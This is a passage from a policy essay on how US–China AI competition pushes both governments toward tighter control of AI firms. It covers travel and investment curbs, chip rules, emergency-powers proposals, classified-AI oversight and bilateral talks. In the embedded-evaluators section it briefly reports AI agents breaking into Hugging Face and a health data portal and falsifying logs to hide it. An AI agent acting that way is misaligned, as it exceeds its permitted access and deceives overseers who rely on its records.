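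Even then, officials would probably first tighten licensing, place more party representatives inside the company and demand access to its models. This is informed speculation, but it fits events so far. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which Beijing began merging China's AI laboratories in mid-2026, but Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent were still separate companies at the end of that year.

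### New limits on travel, investment and chips

In 2026 the Chinese government extended its control to decisions that AI companies had mostly made themselves, starting with whether their staff could travel abroad. Officials had "advised" AI executives in March 2025 to avoid the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026, leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* explains that officials now decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

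In September officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules cover. Separate, public rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. The approval requirement may backfire, since it gives ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be covered.

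In April the planning agency then told several start-ups, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. The immediate cause was Meta's purchase, for more than $2 billion, of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Rules in force by July also cover Chinese companies' activities abroad. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) says they apply even to sending experts to another country or training people there.

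Washington has also restricted these investments, fearing that American money will help China build the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that the Treasury widened its limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips in October. Chinese officials fear that the investments will help Americans take the technology away. A Chinese founder who wants American capital now needs to satisfy both governments.

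The pressure over chips came from the United States. New rules that took effect on November 19 require a license before data centers outside the United States can rent significant computing power to Chinese customers. Such centers supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing available to Chinese companies, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Within weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia products and was considering shifting up to half of that, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

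The American rule may increase Beijing's power over Chinese companies. A model that a company trains in Malaysia is partly out of Chinese officials' reach, and offshore computing is one thing that might provoke them to take harsher measures. By blocking offshore computing, Washington is pushing the work back to data centers that the Chinese state can monitor.

Some of the power will go to large companies instead. Alibaba plans to buy more from T-Head, its own chip unit, and Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Smaller developers have no such suppliers. Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, and Z.ai is already behind schedule on its next flagship model. If domestic chips stay scarce, China may end up with fewer developers as well as a stronger state.

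### What rivalry adds in China

The Chinese state built much of its power over technology for domestic reasons and without an AI race. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, the Yale China scholar Nicholas Bequelin traces its surveillance system to the party's fear of unrest after the 1989 protests and the fall of the Soviet Union. The authorities put up cameras in the 1990s and built a national internet filter soon after. They began feeding personal and biometric data from Xinjiang into software in 2016 to help decide whom to detain there. By some estimates, they held up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people.

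The crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020 also had mainly domestic aims. Regulators stopped the $34 billion share sale of Ant Group, the finance company Jack Ma founded, and fined other firms or refused their mergers. The government said it was acting against the "disorderly expansion of capital", according to Public Seminar's review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*. The United States had already restricted supplies to Huawei the year before, and a leadership that cared only about that rivalry might have protected its strongest companies instead of weakening them. But the crackdown may have steered money and talent from consumer apps toward chips and other strategic technology, so rivalry perhaps played some part.

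Rivalry explains more of China's actions since then. The government had wanted a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, but many companies kept buying Nvidia's products because they were better. The American export controls of October 2022 made dependence on American chips look dangerous, and later controls made it impractical. By May 2026, Chinese firms had 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips.

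| Measure in China | Main purpose | Likely without the American rivalry? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping Ant's share sale and fining technology firms (from 2020) | Control over big companies and finance | Yes |
| Registering chatbots (2023) | Control over speech | Yes |
| Pooling data in a national company (2026) | Economic growth and better AI | Probably |
| Replacing foreign chips | Independence from foreign suppliers | Yes, but more slowly |
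| Travel approval for private AI staff (2026) | Keeping knowledge in China | Probably not in this form |
| Approval for American investment (2026) | Keeping companies in Chinese hands | Probably not |

In China, which was already centralized, rivalry has mostly moved power from companies and individuals to the government. It could take little from the courts or the legislature, which had never been independent. Comparing how much power governments have would therefore be misleading. China faces intense outside pressure and has one of the most powerful executives in the world, but its executive was powerful long before the AI race. Changes made after the pressure grew are better evidence, and the new limits on travel and investment support the thesis.

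Chinese officials treat foreign and domestic dangers together. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States and listed threats to party rule among the technology's risks. Two months earlier, Xi had urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Mint. He meant American export controls, but the criticism would also apply to a rule requiring an engineer's children to ask permission to go on holiday.

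### How each government reacts to the other

The United States and China may each be tightening control of AI partly in response to the other. The Cairo Review describes how this could happen even if neither plans to nationalize anything. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and reports of Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values constrain it. American analysts see Chinese registration rules and state investment as proof that Beijing's laboratories are private in name only. Each side then has a reason to bring its own laboratories closer to the state, which gives the other more evidence for its view.

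American executives add to the suspicion when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. They may mean only that it is dangerous, but officials in Beijing who assume that the companies speak for Washington could take this as a statement of military intent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, has rejected the comparison, pointing out that people use his chips for video games and medical imaging.

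The evidence for the Chinese half of this loop is fairly good. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos was one of their reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They were reacting to a private company's product and to what an American agency might do with it. The travel and investment rules were also largely meant to keep technology away from the United States, although the purchase of Manus was a commercial deal, not an act of the American government.

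There is less evidence that Washington tightens control at home because Beijing does. The November rule on rented computing came after Chinese companies had spent years getting around export controls, and AP's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) links its timing to the scandal over Huang's ties to a Chinese executive. The rule restricts foreigners' use of American chips and gives the government little new power over American laboratories. Trump has more often cited China as a reason to leave those laboratories alone. American technology and export controls have led Beijing to tighten its hold on Chinese companies, but Chinese state steering seems so far to have had a weaker and more mixed effect in Washington.

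Even a real feedback loop need not end in nationalization. Suppose that each government answers any increase in the other's control with an increase half as large. An American step of one unit would lead to a Chinese step of a half, then an American step of a quarter, and so on. The total American increase would approach

1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.33

and stop there. It would grow without limit only if the two governments responded so strongly that the product of their responses was one or more. Nobody can measure control in such units, but mutual suspicion can clearly make both governments more controlling without driving either to seize its laboratories.

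The risk of losing foreign customers also gives Washington and Beijing a reason not to restrict access to their models. When Washington restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, it reminded businesses abroad that they could lose an American model overnight, perhaps without ever learning why. The Cairo Review predicts that such episodes will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it. Beijing would lose much of that advantage if it went ahead with limits on foreign access to its own best models.

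## Proposals for limiting powers claimed in the name of competition

Reformers have proposed ways to interrupt each of the four steps by which a foreign danger can lead to a lasting centralization of power at home. Almost all these proposals depend on a legislature or courts that the executive does not control, so they could be far more effective in the United States than in China.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

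Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, tried to prevent the last step, in which temporary powers become permanent. He expected more attacks like those of September 11, 2001, and feared that each would cause a panic and a new set of repressive laws. He did not trust judges alone to resist.

Under his scheme, the president could declare an emergency after a major terrorist attack and detain suspects without the usual evidence. The declaration would lapse within a week, or two if Congress was not in session, unless a majority approved it. That approval would last two or three months. Each further extension would last two months and need a larger majority, up to 80 percent. In a short version published in The American Prospect, both houses would vote.

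| Vote | Share needed | Votes out of 100 | Votes out of 435 | Opponents who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week or two | More than half | 51 | 218 | 50 of 100, or 218 of 435 |
| After about two months | 60% | 60 | 261 | 41 or 175 |
| After about four months | 70% | 70 | 305 | 31 or 131 |
| After about six months, and every two months from then on | 80% | 80 | 348 | 21 or 88 |

These figures are based on the assumption that every member votes and the first approval lasts two months. They don't account for the vice president's power to break a tie in the Senate.

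An American party could rarely renew an emergency alone. Even the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Democrats won in November 2026 would leave a party two votes short of the 60 percent threshold in the House and four short in the Senate. Ackerman expected this to make presidents use their powers cautiously from the start, because they would soon need their opponents' votes. Legislators could also vote for the emergency during the panic and against renewing it a few months later without looking weak.

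The opposition would need information to vote sensibly, so Ackerman would give it most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all government documents. For each committee, the opposition would nominate three of its members for chair, and the legislative majority would choose the one it found least objectionable.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority can keep an emergency going for about the first three months, but every later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, enough to renew an emergency without any other party's votes. Ackerman therefore wanted thresholds that kept rising.

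The obvious weakness is that a frustrated majority could repeal the scheme by an ordinary vote. Ackerman replied that repeal would be politically difficult, because members would have to attack a safeguard that Congress had adopted in calmer times. If they succeeded, he argued, the Supreme Court would have a clear warning to examine the new powers closely. He admitted that neither political resistance nor close scrutiny by the Court was guaranteed.

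Other critics thought Ackerman gave up too much. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that he would set aside much of ordinary constitutional law during an emergency while leaving the executive's powers vague. They also doubted that a country could treat such a period as an exception and then forget it. This is a serious objection to detention without evidence, but it matters less for AI because Congress could put end dates on economic powers without suspending anyone's rights.

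### Emergency votes in a race without an end

Ackerman's own rules would not allow emergency powers for an AI race, because they require an actual attack. He included this requirement because security agencies always report serious threats, usually in secret, so a president could find evidence of danger at any time. He left open whether requiring larger majorities for each renewal of emergency powers suits wars between states. Canada, whose law he partly admired, requires its parliament to vote again every 30 days in a public order emergency but only every 120 days in a war.

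If Congress applied the scheme to AI anyway, renewing a power would soon require 80 percent support, and would continue to for as long as the rivalry lasted. When the parties disagreed about China, 21 senators could end a power the country still needed. When they agreed, renewal could become routine, as it has for the Defense Production Act. Ackerman thought modern societies were too divided to sustain such large majorities for long, but hostility to China is one of the few things leaders of both American parties share.

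The scheme would also be harder to defend in court. Ackerman justified requiring a supermajority on the grounds that the Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus only in exceptional conditions. In the 1990s, he had opposed a similar 60 percent rule for tax increases. Control over chips and AI companies looks much more like taxation than detention, so his argument for a supermajority would not cover it.

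Letting powers expire on a set date unless ordinary majorities in Congress renew them would avoid this problem. For example, Congress could let the president direct private compute to a government project for six months at a time. He would have to persuade both houses to extend that power, whereas under the National Emergencies Act Congress has to act to stop him. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule trust politics to restrain presidents, and an expiry date would at least force a political decision. Congress should use ordinary law for permanent needs, such as incident reports from AI companies.

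Expiry dates can limit only powers that Congress grants. The Trump administration has gained influence over AI companies mainly through contracts, voluntary testing and private pressure, which no vote in Congress ends. Legislators and judges need to know how officials are using that influence before they can limit it.

### Overseeing classified AI

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) argues that AI makes national security decisions doubly hard to oversee, because the government already classifies much of what it does and people struggle to understand how AI systems reason. National security agencies are racing to adopt these systems, mostly in classified settings, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025).

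Overseeing a secret surveillance system requires both access to it and the technical skill to test it. A member of an intelligence committee might read the secret file on a system and still not learn why it flagged a particular American, while an engineer who could find out by testing the system usually has no security clearance.

In a 2023 article for Lawfare, Deeks proposed that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI much as it regulates covert action. The law on covert action requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees, although in extraordinary cases the president may inform only eight congressional leaders. A similar law for AI would make it harder for new powers to grow unnoticed and would make one identifiable person responsible for each of the most dangerous uses. But lawmakers would learn little from the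 notices about how well a system worked unless they included error rates, test results and a record of how often officials overruled the system.

Judges have less opportunity to check secret programs. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that officials were likely to monitor them. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside advisers, including technical ones, and it could ask one to test an AI system. Without that help, judges may treat a system's complexity as a reason to trust the executive, as the appeals judges did in one of the two conflicting Anthropic rulings.

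Supporters of rapid military adoption can object that China faces fewer legal limits, a difference that Deeks expects to test democracies' commitment to lawful AI. American agencies could fall behind if they have to explain every system before using it. But a rule limited to high-risk uses would not affect most systems, and presidents have run covert operations quickly under similar rules. A system that hasn't been tested properly may also fail in a war.

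More troublingly, well-informed overseers may push the executive to go faster, as Congress's atomic energy committee did. Ackerman's idea of letting the opposition lead oversight would help, since its members gain by exposing failures. The United States will test this without any reform from January 2027, when Democrats will chair the committees in both houses under a Republican president. Democrats could still decide that looking tough on China wins more votes than protecting civil liberties.

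### Bills on the military's own use of AI

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would give the government more power over companies. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills that would limit what the government does itself: the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Congress has passed neither. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Kelly's bills aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads.

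Requiring a human decision may achieve little if the human approves whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war, unless governments define which decisions people must make. Protecting officers' skills would partly address this problem, because officers who can still do the job without AI are better able to notice its mistakes. It would also keep the military dependent on people who can refuse an unlawful order.

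### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

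An evaluator inside a company can examine models during training and internal use, long before customers see them. An auditor who arrives later must rely on records that may be false. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

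Embedded evaluators could affect who gains power as the government works more closely with AI companies. If they were free to publish their findings or testify, they would give Congress a source of information independent of both the companies and the National Security Agency, which tests new models in secret. They might also detect a model secretly trained to serve one person.

A company that volunteers to admit evaluators can choose agreeable ones and remove the rest, as the signers of the September accord can with their auditors. A law could guarantee evaluators access and protect them from dismissal. The SAFE AI Act would go further by using government employees as evaluators, but they would answer to an administration that might want to hide a model's abilities or punish its maker.

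Government employment does not guarantee independence. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed one of them, Carmen Segarra, who later said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her account. AI evaluators would probably be harder to silence if all large developers paid for them through a common fee and the law required them to send the same report to Congress, the regulator and the developer's board.

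### Dividing power among the state, firms and citizens

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, warns against weakening the state too much. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. AGI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or by giving private groups so much power that nobody could govern them.

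Bullock and his coauthors recommend technical safeguards, human oversight within government agencies, and rules that change as the technology does. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a wider system of checks and balances among people, companies, the state and AI systems, which it treats as a fourth holder of power. Both sets of proposals, like keeping several AI projects instead of one, would act on the second step of the causal chain, where leaders decide that competition requires them to pool resources.

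One example of such a division is a rule requiring developers to report dangerous models to a regulator, a congressional committee and, after a delay, the public. This would strengthen the government without giving the executive a monopoly on the information. Companies would control the information if developers reported only to their boards, and the president would control it if they reported only to an intelligence agency. States could also enforce the rule, as California already does with its own law.

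Nobody can measure whether state and society are in balance, so both sides in almost any dispute could claim to be restoring that balance. A government that shares authority may also act more slowly than a centralized rival. The Cold War suggests that a country can decide more slowly without losing a long contest, at least if it is rich and has allies. Legislators can also judge each proposal by a simpler test than balance, which is to ask who could stop the person gaining the power and how they would find out that they needed to.

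### The US–China dialogue on AI

Governments could also try to make the rivalry less dangerous, which would weaken the case for centralizing power. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at the time that he wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors".

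At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese leaders scheduled talks for November and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said in November that the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

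Many details of the warning channel remained undecided. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Cooperation would thus require companies in both countries to give information to the state, though for a narrower purpose than winning a race.

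Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Unlike the first phrase, the second could permit autonomy in smaller operations. According to VOA, the agreement appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

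The dialogue has not yet made the contest seem less urgent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the administration restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the two countries' relations would allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

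A channel for reporting accidents can still be useful. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a prompt warning from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Avoiding such a crisis would also give both governments one less reason to claim new emergency powers. But leaders who share warnings while trying to win the race can still use it to justify the powers they already have.

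### Checking whether a rival keeps its word

The usual objection to agreements with a rival is that the rival may cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

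Cheating does more harm under some agreements than others. A government that hides an accident from the warning channel leaves its rival little worse off than if the channel did not exist. A promise to limit training is riskier, because a cheater might gain a decisive lead. But large training runs need many chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could measure. The promise about military decisions is the hardest to verify, because a programmer could change a few lines of software after the inspectors left and let a weapon fire without permission.

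Even imperfect inspections can build confidence. Suppose that inspectors visit once a month and have a 20 percent chance each time of noticing a secret training run. Over six visits, their chance of noticing it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. Let p be the chance, before any visit, that the rival is complying, and let d be the chance that inspectors would have caught it cheating. If they find nothing, the chance that it is complying rises to

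p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 50 percent and d at 74 percent, the result is about 79 percent. That would exceed the 72 percent a country needed before it would hold back in the harsher version of the trust dilemma, where losing the race scored −20.

The calculation assumes that each visit is an independent chance to catch the rival and that inspectors can reach every important site. But a cheater could train a model in a third country, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia. It would also have about a one in four chance of finishing a six-month run undetected. The United States could accept that risk more easily while China is short of chips, because it would have more time to respond. But U.S. export controls may make later verification harder, since Chinese companies that switch to domestic chips no longer appear in Nvidia's sales records.

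Washington and Beijing also disagree about who should set the rules. Yeni Şafak reports that China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The two countries could inspect each other without an international agency, but each would have to admit its main rival to its most sensitive data centers.

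An agreement to reduce the rivalry could itself make the president freer to act without Congress. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, who can read its terms and ask how inspectors would enforce them. Senators had no text of the Shenzhen understanding to examine. It rests on what two leaders told each other in private, and either could abandon it without a vote.
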